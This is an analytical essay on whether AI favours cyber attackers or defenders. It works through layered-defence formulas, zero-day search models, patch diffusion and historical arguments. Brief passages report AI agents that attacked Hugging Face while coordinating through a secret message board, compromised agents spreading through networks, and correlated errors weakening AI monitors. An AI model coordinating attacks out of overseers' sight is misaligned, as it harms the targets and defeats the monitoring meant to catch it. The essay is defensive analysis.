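Speed may eventually force defenders to automate. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that a delay of several dozen seconds may make it impossible to intercept a target flying at 500 to 700 kilometres per hour. At 600 kilometres per hour, a drone covers five kilometres in 30 seconds. In that time, a person or software has to identify it and choose a weapon, while saving scarce missiles for worse threats.

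### Chismon's argument about cyber defence

People who defend computers often can't tell whether a defence worked, whereas an air-defence crew can usually see whether its interceptor hit. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks this uncertainty is one reason cyber defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported his argument in September.

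Chismon begins with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones. Attackers can easily tell whether they have succeeded, because the code that exploits a flaw either works or doesn't, and malware on the victim's machine either contacts its owner or doesn't. Automated tools are good at this kind of task because they can try many variations and keep whatever works. Success is harder for defenders to judge, because a month with no detected intrusion may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is still inside.

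Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails can often try again. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the staff's remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that brings down the company's IT, except that the botched defence would leave them someone to blame. He concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

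An attacker can therefore tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable to a defender. If an attacker's AI agent succeeds once in 100 tries, 1,000 tries produce ten break-ins. If a defender's agent makes 1,000 changes and one in 100 causes an outage, the company has inflicted ten outages on itself.

Human review also limits how much a defender can save with AI. Suppose an attack costs $1 million in skilled work, and an adequate defence costs $1 million in skilled work plus $3 million for people to check and approve changes. The cost multiple is 4. If AI makes the skilled work ten times cheaper for both sides but the checking costs the same, the attack costs $100,000 and the defence $3.1 million, so the multiple rises to 31. The defender spends less than before, but an attacker who still spends $1 million can now mount ten such attacks.

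### Replies to Chismon

Defenders control the network being attacked, so they can build a copy of it and let AI attack the copy, where a mistake harms nobody. After a repair, they can run the same attack again to see whether it still works, which gives them the test of success that Chismon finds missing.

The NCSC is planning something like this. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, and that they might not need a person to intervene. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, the NCSC says that the government is already finding flaws that would once have taken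 weeks or months to discover, and Martin notes that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer.

However, a copy never matches the live network exactly, and repeating a known attack shows only that this attack now fails. The reply is persuasive for finding and repairing flaws, but less so for detecting an intruder who has entered with a stolen password, where the defender still has no clear signal.

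Another reply is that one repair can protect millions of people. Defence usually costs more when there are more people to protect, but the cost of a software repair is spread across everyone who uses the program. If a company spends $1 million to find and fix a flaw in a program with ten million users, the cost is ten cents per user. An attacker who paid to find the same flaw can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update.

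The weak point is installation. *The dual-use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that attackers can reuse their work across many weak targets, while defence has to work in each particular, messy environment. It gives abandoned software packages and small teams as examples. A company that tests an update on its own machines can't test it on every customer's, and a faulty update can reach as many people as a good one. Chismon's worry therefore applies again at this last step, most of all to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences.

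Defenders can also begin with actions that are easy to undo, so that false alarms cost less. Suppose one alarm in 500 is real, and acting on a real one saves $100,000. Acting on every alarm then saves an average of $200 per alarm, before counting the cost of false alarms. With the same detector, letting software act alone makes sense if it cuts off a single laptop for a few minutes and a false alarm costs $50 in lost work, but not if it shuts down a payment system and a false alarm costs $20,000.

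Chismon agrees with much of this. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts, and the NCSC advises defenders to judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. But he says that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and that organisations can't wait for a solution. His case is strongest for changes that are hard to reverse on systems that have to keep running, such as a hospital's patient record system. It is much weaker for a software company checking its code before release, because the company's AI can search for flaws as freely as any attacker's.

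### What a cost multiple leaves out

A cost multiple doesn't count the losses that the defence prevents. When Houthi forces in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea, news reports contrasted the US Navy's $2 million missiles with $2,000 drones. CSIS replied that the missiles protected a route that carried about 10 percent of the world's seaborne trade in 2023. The thousand-to-one ratio also depends on a very low price for the drones. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, from the NATO-affiliated centre JAPCC, puts the Houthi weapons at $30,000 to $1 million each and the ratio at between 2:1 and 100:1.

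Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, argues in Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that defenders should compare an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents. His example is a $4 million interceptor that protects a $2.5 billion destroyer. At those prices, firing the interceptor is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by more than about one in 625, even if the incoming drone cost almost nothing.

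A cheaper defence can also be riskier. In one Red Sea engagement, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile with its rapid-fire gun, whose rounds probably cost less than the missile. But CSIS points out that the missile had come within a mile of a ship worth roughly $2 billion. The crew would probably have accepted a worse cost multiple to stop the missile farther away.

Whether a defensive shot is worth its cost depends on the value of the target, but the defender also has to be able to pay for the next thousand shots. If the cost multiple is 100, a defender has to spend $100 million to match an attacker with $1 million. A large state could pay that easily, but a hospital couldn't, however many lives depended on it.

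A poor defender may be unable to afford even a low multiple. Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's. If both countries spent the same share of their income on attack and defence, Ukraine could afford a multiple of only about 0.1, far below the 0.9 for its interceptor drones. Zelenskyy says Russia plans to spend $12 billion next year on jet drones and similar weapons. At a multiple of 0.9, Ukraine would need $10.8 billion to counter them, which helps explain why it asks its allies for money as well as missiles.

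Rich defenders are also limited by how many interceptors factories can make. Lockheed Martin produced about 600 PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, according to Just Security, and Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. In March 2026, early in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, defenders fired more than 800 Patriot interceptors in three days, according to Zelenskyy (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). A replacement takes 34 to 36 months to produce, according to *US Army multiplies PAC-3 MSE missile production by four* (Army Recognition, 2025). By contrast, Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025.

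## Scale of harm: when one successful attack is too many

How much a defender must spend also depends on how many successful attacks it can bear. On 12 October 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying for her party's conference. She survived. In a statement afterwards, reprinted by The Journal, the IRA warned that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always. People in computer security make the same argument when they say that an attacker needs to be right only once.

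The argument is sound for an assassination, because nobody can reverse one. But the IRA still lost something by failing. According to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*, the bomber hid the device in the hotel 24 days in advance, and the police later caught him.

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine common arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyberspace, including the argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and nine for a defender's. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that a failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it reveals the attacker's methods or equipment. But an attacker who wants to stay inside a network has to break in again every time the defenders remove it. And if the attack is only useful during a crisis, the defenders may need to hold out only until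 the crisis ends. AI probably strengthens the attacker's side of this argument, because software can keep trying after repeated failures that would discourage a person.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and a defence stops 99.9 percent of them, about ten succeed. When each success is a fraud that costs a bank $5,000, the bank loses about $50,000 a year and may sensibly decide that stopping the last ten isn't worth the money. The same defence is close to useless if each success could start a pandemic, because it still leaves about ten chances of one every year.

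If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, then N attempts produce N × q successes on average. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With 10,000 attempts a year, keeping this chance under 1 percent requires q to be below about one in a million. The defence has to stop 99.9999 percent of attempts, so it can let through only a thousandth as many as before. Even that may not be safe enough, because a 1 percent chance each year adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years. Keeping the 50-year chance under 1 percent would require q to be below about one in 50 million.

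The more harm one successful attack can do, the lower the chance of attacker success, q, that a defender can tolerate, and the higher the cost multiple. How much higher depends on how quickly q falls as the defender spends more. Under the toy formula, in which the attacker's chance equals its share of all spending, reducing q from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the cost multiple from 999 to 999,999. If real defences improved that slowly, almost nobody could afford to prevent a catastrophe.

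### Recoverable, irreversible and self-spreading harm

Harm is recoverable if a defender can repair it at a tolerable cost, for example by refunding a customer or restoring files from a backup. Lohn's survey describes most cyberattacks so far as closer to nuisances than disasters, although the NotPetya worm caused billions of dollars in losses. Defenders can often prepare for a successful attack by keeping backups, paper ballots and manual controls, or by not connecting the most dangerous systems to the internet. These measures limit the damage but don't make an attack less likely to succeed. AI could weaken these protections. For example, if a self-driving car has no steering wheel, nobody can take over after an attacker disables its software.

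Some irreversible harm is tolerable. A hospital can't make a leaked medical record secret again, but it can survive the leak. The "only once" argument applies only if a single successful attack would do more harm than the defender can accept, which usually means harm that is both permanent and very large. Recoverable losses can also become intolerable if there are enough of them.

Some attacks, such as computer worms and pathogens, keep spreading without further work from the attacker. If each infected machine infects two others, one infection becomes 2,047 after ten rounds. If each infects half a machine on average, the total stays at about two. A defence that cuts the number of successful attacks from ten to one prevents 90 percent of the losses from fraud, but it prevents very little if one success is enough to start an epidemic.

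A defender who fails to stop an attack can still slow its spread. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate that if each compromised AI agent would compromise two others on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80 percent of the network. Dividing the network into 16 isolated segments confines an outbreak that starts in one segment to 5 percent of the network. But an attacker who can start an outbreak in every segment reaches 80 percent again, so the segments also need separate passwords and suppliers.

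### Why a few more layers can offset many more attacks

An attacker who needs only one successful attack may still have to get past several defences in the course of it. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Lohn turns this into a formula for the chance of at least one breach:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

Here p is the chance that one layer of defence fails to stop an attempt, n is the number of layers, and N is the number of attempts. An attempt succeeds only if all n layers fail, which happens with probability pⁿ if they fail independently. The rest of the formula accounts for repeated attempts, with pⁿ in place of q.

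If each layer stops 90 percent of attempts (p = 0.1), three layers together stop 99.9 percent, which is the defence that let ten attacks through. Six layers stop all but one in a million. Doubling the number of layers therefore makes a successful attack a thousand times less likely. After that, each additional layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts:

| Attempts a year | Layers needed to keep the chance of any breach under 1 percent |
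|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 12 |

This is because each new attempt only adds to the attacker's chances, while each new layer multiplies them by p, the probability that the layer fails. When L is small, an attacker facing n layers needs approximately L / pⁿ attempts to have a probability L of at least one success, and that number grows exponentially with n. Adding layers has a similar effect even when they are much weaker. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time limit the chance of any breach by five attackers to one in a thousand. Keeping the same limit against five million attackers would take about 16 or 17 more layers.

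The missile model has the same exponential term, but every missile needs its own interceptors, so a larger attack always needs a much larger defence. By contrast, one firewall can check a million connections. However, each layer of defence may slow down computers or annoy their users, and Lohn suggests that this may limit how many layers a defender can add.

Defenders can offset an increase in the number of attacks more easily than an increase in attackers' skill. Suppose AI makes attackers skilled enough that each layer fails 30 percent of the time instead of 10. Six layers would then let through about seven of 10,000 attempts, and the defender would need 12 layers to bring the chance of any attempt succeeding back under 1 percent. Lohn's earlier *Defense in Depth* (2019) observes that companies with valuable data may face many unskilled attackers, while armies and critical infrastructure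 may face a few very skilled ones. If AI makes unskilled attackers very skilled, a company could face many skilled attackers.

Some layers of defence only delay attackers until the defenders notice them. In Lohn's model, speeding up both sides equally doesn't change any single attack's chance of success. Attackers can make more attempts in the same time, but a few extra layers can offset the added risk. The defender is much worse off if only the attacker speeds up. Suppose there are 20 layers, and each takes the attacker as long to pass as the defenders need, on average, to notice the attack. The attack then has about a one in 500 million chance of getting through unnoticed. If the attacker doubles its speed, the chance rises to about one in 22,000. Defenders can deliberately slow some steps, for example by requiring a person to approve large file transfers.

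### Attackers who learn from failure

In the basic formula, every attempt starts from scratch, but an attacker who has guessed a password doesn't need to guess it again. So Lohn adds a second model, in which a layer stays broken for the attacker who broke it. Each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice the attacker, and if they do, they remove the attacker and repair every broken layer.

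In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes 20 tries to break on average, and the defenders have a 5 percent chance of detecting each try. An average attacker fails 19 times at each layer, or 285 times in all. The chance that none of those failures is detected is 0.95 to the power of 285, or about one in 2.2 million. Lohn concludes that the chance of a breach by any of the 100,000 attackers is less than 5 percent.

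However, this calculation gives every attacker average luck. Suppose that each try instead has an independent one in 20 chance of breaking the layer. Some attackers will then break several layers on their first few tries, before the defenders have had much chance to notice them. The chance of passing one layer unnoticed is

0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

and the chance of passing all 15 is about one in 22,000. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers would be expected to succeed, and at least one breach would be almost certain. Lohn's general conclusion survives, because 22 layers would bring the chance of any breach back under 5 percent. But a defender who relied on his figure of 15 would be badly exposed.

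The result is also very sensitive to how well defenders detect attacks and how quickly attackers learn. If AI helped attackers halve the detection rate to 2.5 percent, about 19 of the 100,000 attackers would get through all 22 layers. In the extreme case Lohn mentions, an attacker learns everything it needs from one failure and always breaks the layer on its second try. It would then fail only 22 times while passing 22 layers, and about 32,000 attackers would get through unnoticed at the original 5 percent detection rate.

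Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That may hold for rival criminals, but it is a poor assumption for many copies of one AI working for the same owner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated through a secret message board. If attackers share how they broke each layer, the others still know how an attacker got in after it is removed, and the defender has to repair those layers before the others can use the information. The model also leaves out an advantage for defenders, which is that a repair made in response to one attacker stops everyone else who had found the same weakness.

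### If one method passes every layer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises recommendations for layered defence for not saying how much protection each layer adds, and points out that multiplying the layers' failure rates is correct only if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, which would all fail together only once in ten billion times. If the ten always failed together, they would fail one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

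Real layers fall between these extremes. A stolen administrator's password, for example, may get a thief past the login, the file permissions and the monitoring software. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that some attacker finds a method that passes every layer, the yearly chance of a breach can't fall below 5 percent. Going from six layers to 12 against 10,000 attempts would then reduce it only from about 5.9 percent to 5 percent, whereas the basic formula gives a fall from 1 percent to one in 100 million. The defender would do better to look for weaknesses the layers share than to add more layers.

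Some attacks face few layers of defence. Lohn's survey gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information from websites. The public had to be able to reach the websites' servers, so there were few other defences in the way. A large part of the internet also used the flawed software, so one discovery exposed many targets.

AI may make the layers more alike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five AI coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of one program. The versions often failed on the same inputs, which would have been rare if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If a company uses similar models to write its software, test it and watch for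 intruders, all of them could miss the same flaw.

Buying more copies of one monitor doesn't solve this. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that if N monitors have errors with correlation r, the variance of their average error is [(1 − r)/N + r] times that of a single monitor. With a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37 percent of a single monitor's, and adding more can never reduce it below 30 percent. A backup that stays disconnected from the network may add more protection than another monitor, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

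Attempts can also be correlated, which helps the defender. If a million copies of a worm use the same method, a layer that stops one usually stops all of them, so they count as roughly one attempt. Lohn worries that AI agents could make each attempt different. How far AI favours attackers here depends partly on whether it varies their methods more than it varies the defences.

### Ordinary losses and catastrophic ones

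Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, conclude that AI agents may favour defence for ordinary losses while favouring offence for rare, irreversible losses that affect a whole system. They derive the claim about rare losses from a series of models, but treat the claim about ordinary losses only as a possibility.

Nagaraj and Lee distinguish attackers by their motives and targets. Most want money, so they choose poorly defended targets and avoid anything that would make a government pursue them. A few want disruption and will attack a system that everyone depends on. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a catastrophic attack of this kind has a 4 percent chance of happening, and every other loss is smaller. The worst 4 percent of outcomes are then all catastrophes, regardless of what ordinary criminals do. Years of records about ordinary crime would provide almost no information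 about those outcomes, so a bank could have an excellent record against fraud and still be unprepared for such an attack.

Better detection can push attackers towards the most harmful attacks. In the model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that the defender can detect and irreversible attacks that it can't. As the defender spends more on detection, detectable attacks achieve less, so the attacker shifts effort to the undetectable ones. In a numerical example, the share of effort that goes into undetectable attacks rises from 14 percent to almost 100 percent, and the harm from them rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units. Total harm still falls, from about 1.08 to 0.40, because the detectable attacks almost disappear. But the lower total isn't clearly a success, because the defender can't recover from the harm that remains.

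Detection also cannot stop the irreversible act itself in this model, because the act takes no time and the defenders learn of it only when it happens. If such acts occur on average once every two years, the chance of at least one in a year is 39 percent, however good the monitoring is. Only prevention, by which Nagaraj and Lee mean removing the ability to do the harm, lowers that chance. For example, a bank could put a hard limit on what a trading agent can order or require separate confirmation before a large payment becomes final. Prevention also gives attackers less reason to try. Defensive AI can therefore help against catastrophes if people use it to find and remove dangerous abilities, but not if they use it only to watch for attacks.

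Much of this follows from the assumptions. The model fixes the attacker's total effort, so detection can redirect an attacker but never make it give up. The model also leaves out arrest and punishment, and a real attacker who fears discovery might stop. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and didn't estimate them from real attacks, so the results can't show how large the effect is or whether AI has already produced it.

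The most important assumption is that the harmful act is instantaneous and comes without warning. This is reasonable for the moment when a payment becomes final, but an intruder usually has to enter the bank's network and gain control of the payment system first. Defenders can prevent the irreversible act by detecting and stopping the intruder at those earlier stages. Lohn's layers can work the same way, provided they stand between the attacker and the irreversible step and no single method defeats them all. If nothing before the harmful step is visible, the defender has to block that step or make the harm survivable.

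## Whether the balance changes as both sides get better tools

AI will probably improve attack and defence at the same time, but Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the two improvements often wouldn't cancel out. If two armies both double in size, or if attackers and defenders both find twice as many software flaws, one side can gain a lot. Which side gains depends on how large the armies were, or how many flaws each side was finding, before the increase.

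### The software-flaw model

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, after the one of a ground invasion, is a contest over zero-days. An attacker searches a program for flaws. Everyone with an interest in fixing the program searches too, and the model treats them as a single defender. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

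E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Here N is the number of flaws in the program, and A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, because it can't find more than N. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. Multiplying the two assumes that both sides search randomly and independently.

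For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort mainly gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found more than half the flaws, it already knows about most of those the attacker finds. If the defender puts in four times as much effort as the attacker throughout, the attacker's expected number of zero-days never exceeds about 0.6, but it still peaks when the defender has found half the flaws.

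The ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's also rises and then falls. The defender needs an effort of 5 to limit an attacker with an effort of 2 to one expected zero-day, a ratio of 2.5. It needs 8 against an attacker with an effort of 5, a ratio of 1.6, and 9 against an attacker with an effort of 10, a ratio of 0.9.

If effort means the ability to find flaws, better AI tools increase effort. A tenfold increase on both sides eliminates the attacker's zero-days if effort rises from 1 to 10, but raises them from about 0.5 to 2.5 if effort rises from 0.5 to 5.

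Large programs may start at the low end of the curve, where each side finds only a small share of the flaws. In a program with 1,000 flaws, if each side finds ten, the attacker expects to have 9.9 zero-days. If both sides get ten times better, the attacker expects 90. The number peaks at 250, when each side finds half the flaws, and falls back to 9.9 only when each side finds 990. Defenders are better off than at the start only beyond that point.

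In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla was more pessimistic than Garfinkel and Dafoe. He argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so fixing those flaws hardly reduces the attackers' supply. His argument holds in their model while both sides find only 1 percent of the flaws, because the defender's fixes then remove only 1 percent of the flaws the attacker finds. It stops holding as the defender approaches full coverage.

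The average number of zero-days an attacker holds can also make the later part of the curve look safer than it is. If each side finds exactly nine of ten flaws, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average, which means a 90 percent chance of having found the one flaw the defender missed. An attacker who can do intolerable harm with a single zero-day is hardly worse off than before until the defender finds the last flaw.

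### Why attackers gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and it also appears in their invasion model. In the earlier example with ten points of attack and equal forces, 0.8 units break through when each side has 1 unit, 1.2 when each has 2 or 3, 0.8 when each has 4, and none when each has 5. Because of its 2:1 advantage, the defender stops the attack with half the force needed to fill the whole border, whereas in the software model it has to find every flaw.

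The historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany went round them through Belgium. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France didn't extend the line, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They list four conditions that are together sufficient for the pattern, though a conflict could show it without meeting all four:

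- Full defence of any one point defeats the attack there. A flaw that the defender has found and fixed is useless even to an attacker who also found it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point, which is saturation.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can probably find a point that it covers much better than the defender does.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

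The attacker starts with no investment and no success. Its success rises at first because there are gaps and it needs to exploit only one, then falls to about zero because the defender has closed every gap.

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition, because interceptors fired in very large numbers would get in each other's way. Growth in both arsenals would then keep favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that drone swarms fail it, because defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore fill the air around a target.

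They left phishing, pathogens and terrorism for later work. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file, seems to fail the first condition, because a trained employee with a good spam filter will still sometimes click. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) reports that click rates have fallen from about 25 percent to 3 percent, still well above zero. In its model, the attacker does best by sending an organisation 26 messages, because sending more makes it too likely that someone raises the alarm. This gives the attacker a 28 percent chance of getting in unnoticed. AI that writes as persuasively as a person who has researched the victim raises the chance to 84 percent, with only nine messages. If automatic detection also improves, from catching 1 percent of messages to catching 25 percent, the chance returns to 28 percent. The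 numbers are illustrative, so the exact match is a coincidence, but in this case better tools on both sides leave the attacker roughly where it began.

Terrorist attacks on crowds probably fail the saturation condition for a duller reason, which is that no city can afford to guard every street.

### Whether the flaws run out

The software model depends on the number of flaws, N, being finite. If N is very large, the share that the defender has missed stays close to 100 percent, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds, and better tools on both sides favour the attacker for as long as either side is likely to keep searching.

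Lohn and Jackson use a different model, in which finding flaws gets harder but needn't stop:

R = C / t^α

The number of new flaws found per week falls as a search continues, and α measures how quickly. The total found eventually levels off if α is above 1, but grows without limit if α is below 1. Experiments with simple fuzzers, which feed a program altered inputs until it crashes, give an α between 2 and 4, and these tools stop finding new flaws within months. For the people who report flaws to companies for rewards, taken together, α is about 0.4. A group like this that finds ten flaws in its first week would find about 107 in the first year and 426 in ten years, and would still be finding one every two weeks at the end.

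AI that searches like a fuzzer would soon run out of flaws it can find, but AI that searches like a creative person might not. Lohn and Jackson therefore suggest that faster tools could be better for defenders than more creative ones, if the aim is to remove a program's flaws before its release. They accept that the number of flaws must be finite, but a program may go out of use before anyone finds them all.

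Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is much more optimistic. After fixing, in a single release, 271 vulnerabilities that an AI model had found, the Firefox team wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite". They argue that Firefox's flaws can only be so obscure, because people designed it in modules so that other people could understand it. They had also seen no AI-found flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

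*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the same model, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. However, finding 75 percent is not yet enough to make the code safe. If attackers independently found 75 percent as well, they would hold almost 19 percent of all the flaws as zero-days, about twice as many as when each side had found 10 percent.

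The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but real programs change all the time. If a program gains 100 flaws a month and its defenders find half of the existing flaws each month, the number left after each month's search settles at 100. If AI lets the defenders find 80 percent a month but also lets the programmers write four times as much code of the same quality, the number left still settles at 100.

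The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to an international scientific review, warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. Mozilla worries that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its flaws could multiply faster than tools can find them. But defenders can search new code before they release it, when attackers usually can't see it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects this to favour defenders for new software. He doubts that all flaws will ever disappear, but thinks the easily found ones could.

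### Fixes that don't reach users

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but someone still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Lohn and Jackson estimate that a typical fix takes about 100 days to reach half of the affected systems. By their formula, about 80 percent are still exposed after 30 days and 8 percent after a year.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. If a share u of machines have installed all available fixes, the average number of flaws that the attacker can use on a machine is

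A × (1 − u × D/N)

as long as neither side's effort exceeds N. With ten flaws and u at 100 percent, this is the original model. With u at 50 percent and equal effort, the attacker has 3.75 usable flaws at effort 5, 4.8 at effort 8 and 5 at effort 10. The number never falls. Unless more than half of all machines are up to date, the defenders' part of the curve doesn't arrive, however good their tools are.

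Even this is too optimistic about defence, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the program and attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI speeds up that work too. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of Lohn and Jackson's work from CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, considers what would happen if attackers could write exploits instantly and defenders could write fixes instantly. After 100 days, 30 percent more systems would be exposed than without those technologies. Defenders would gain little because most fixes already exist when a flaw becomes public, and installing them would take as long as before.

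Faster installation helps far more. If fixes were installed at five times today's speed, only about 3 percent of systems would still lack one after 100 days, compared with half at the current speed. It is less clear whether AI can speed up installation. Schneier suggests that it could test updates on a copy of the customer's network, but he is less confident that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, and some old devices can't be updated at all. *Beyond Model Restrictions*, from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, Aspen Digital, concludes that new models have so far made it much faster to find flaws but not to repair them.

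### When both sides find the same flaws

The defender does better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. If each side independently finds five of ten flaws, the attacker gets 2.5 zero-days on average. If both sides ran an identical tool that always found the same five, the attacker would get none. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might overlap more in what they find than human researchers do, which could offset the attacker's early gains. They therefore could not say which side automation would help in the short run.

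Some evidence of overlap now comes from Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that flaws found with AI routinely surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), says duplicate reports now arrive daily, which had never happened before. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, said the duplicates had made its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

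These duplicates come from people who report what they find, and attackers may search differently. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* points out that attackers already concentrate on code that public fuzzing tools are known not to cover. Overlap also helps defenders only if the fix arrives before an attacker uses the flaw. The Linux maintainers treat an AI-found flaw as public knowledge once someone reports it, because they assume others have found it too. An attacker who finds the same flaw on the same day can use it until users install the fix.

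### Socher's argument that cheap intelligence saturates everything

Richard Socher, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in *AI Safety Paradox* that superintelligence will help defenders even though an attacker needs to succeed only once. A system has a large but finite number of possible attack routes. Defending one route costs c, mostly for intelligence, so a defender with a budget of B can cover B/c routes. As intelligence gets cheaper, c falls towards zero, and the defender can eventually afford to cover every route.

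This argument is also about saturation, but Socher describes only the end of the process. Suppose a system has a million attack routes, the defender has $100 million, the attacker has $50 million, and each route costs the same to defend as to attack. At $1,000 per route, the defender covers 100,000 routes and the attacker 50,000. If both choose routes at random, about 45,000 of the attacker's routes are undefended. At $200 per route, about 125,000 are undefended. At $100, the defender can cover every route, so none are. Socher's conclusion is correct for these numbers, but the fall in price from $1,000 to $200 almost triples the attacker's opportunities.

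He acknowledges that the argument fails if the number of attack routes is infinite, or if attackers' costs fall massively and defenders' don't. The second exception is broader than it may seem, because any part of c that isn't spent on intelligence, such as testing, manufacturing or persuading people to install something, won't fall to zero when the price of intelligence does. If that part is $300 per route, the defender in the example can never cover more than a third of the routes, while an attacker without such costs could eventually try them all.

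Socher estimates, from an AI agent's analysis, that only about 40,000 viable variants of viruses could attack the human body, and imagines an AI that prepares vaccines or treatments for all of them in advance. Designing 40,000 vaccines might become cheap, but testing them and giving them to eight billion people would still be expensive, and nobody could take them all.

His argument fits software better, where copying a fix costs almost nothing. He adds that defenders can predict attacks more easily when both sides have the same open-source AI, which is a form of the overlap that helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

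### The historical record

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will shift the balance much, because earlier technologies seem not to have done so. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor caused the disaster that someone in 1970 might have expected if told how much computing power every terrorist would have. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

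His tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend too. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security. If every side needs both attack and defence, a technology that favours one over the other may not change which side has the advantage.

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024). He first objects that deaths in war don't measure the balance, because the balance between two opponents can shift without changing the death rate, or can change it in an unexpected direction. In the First World War, for example, strong defences made the fighting longer and probably bloodier.

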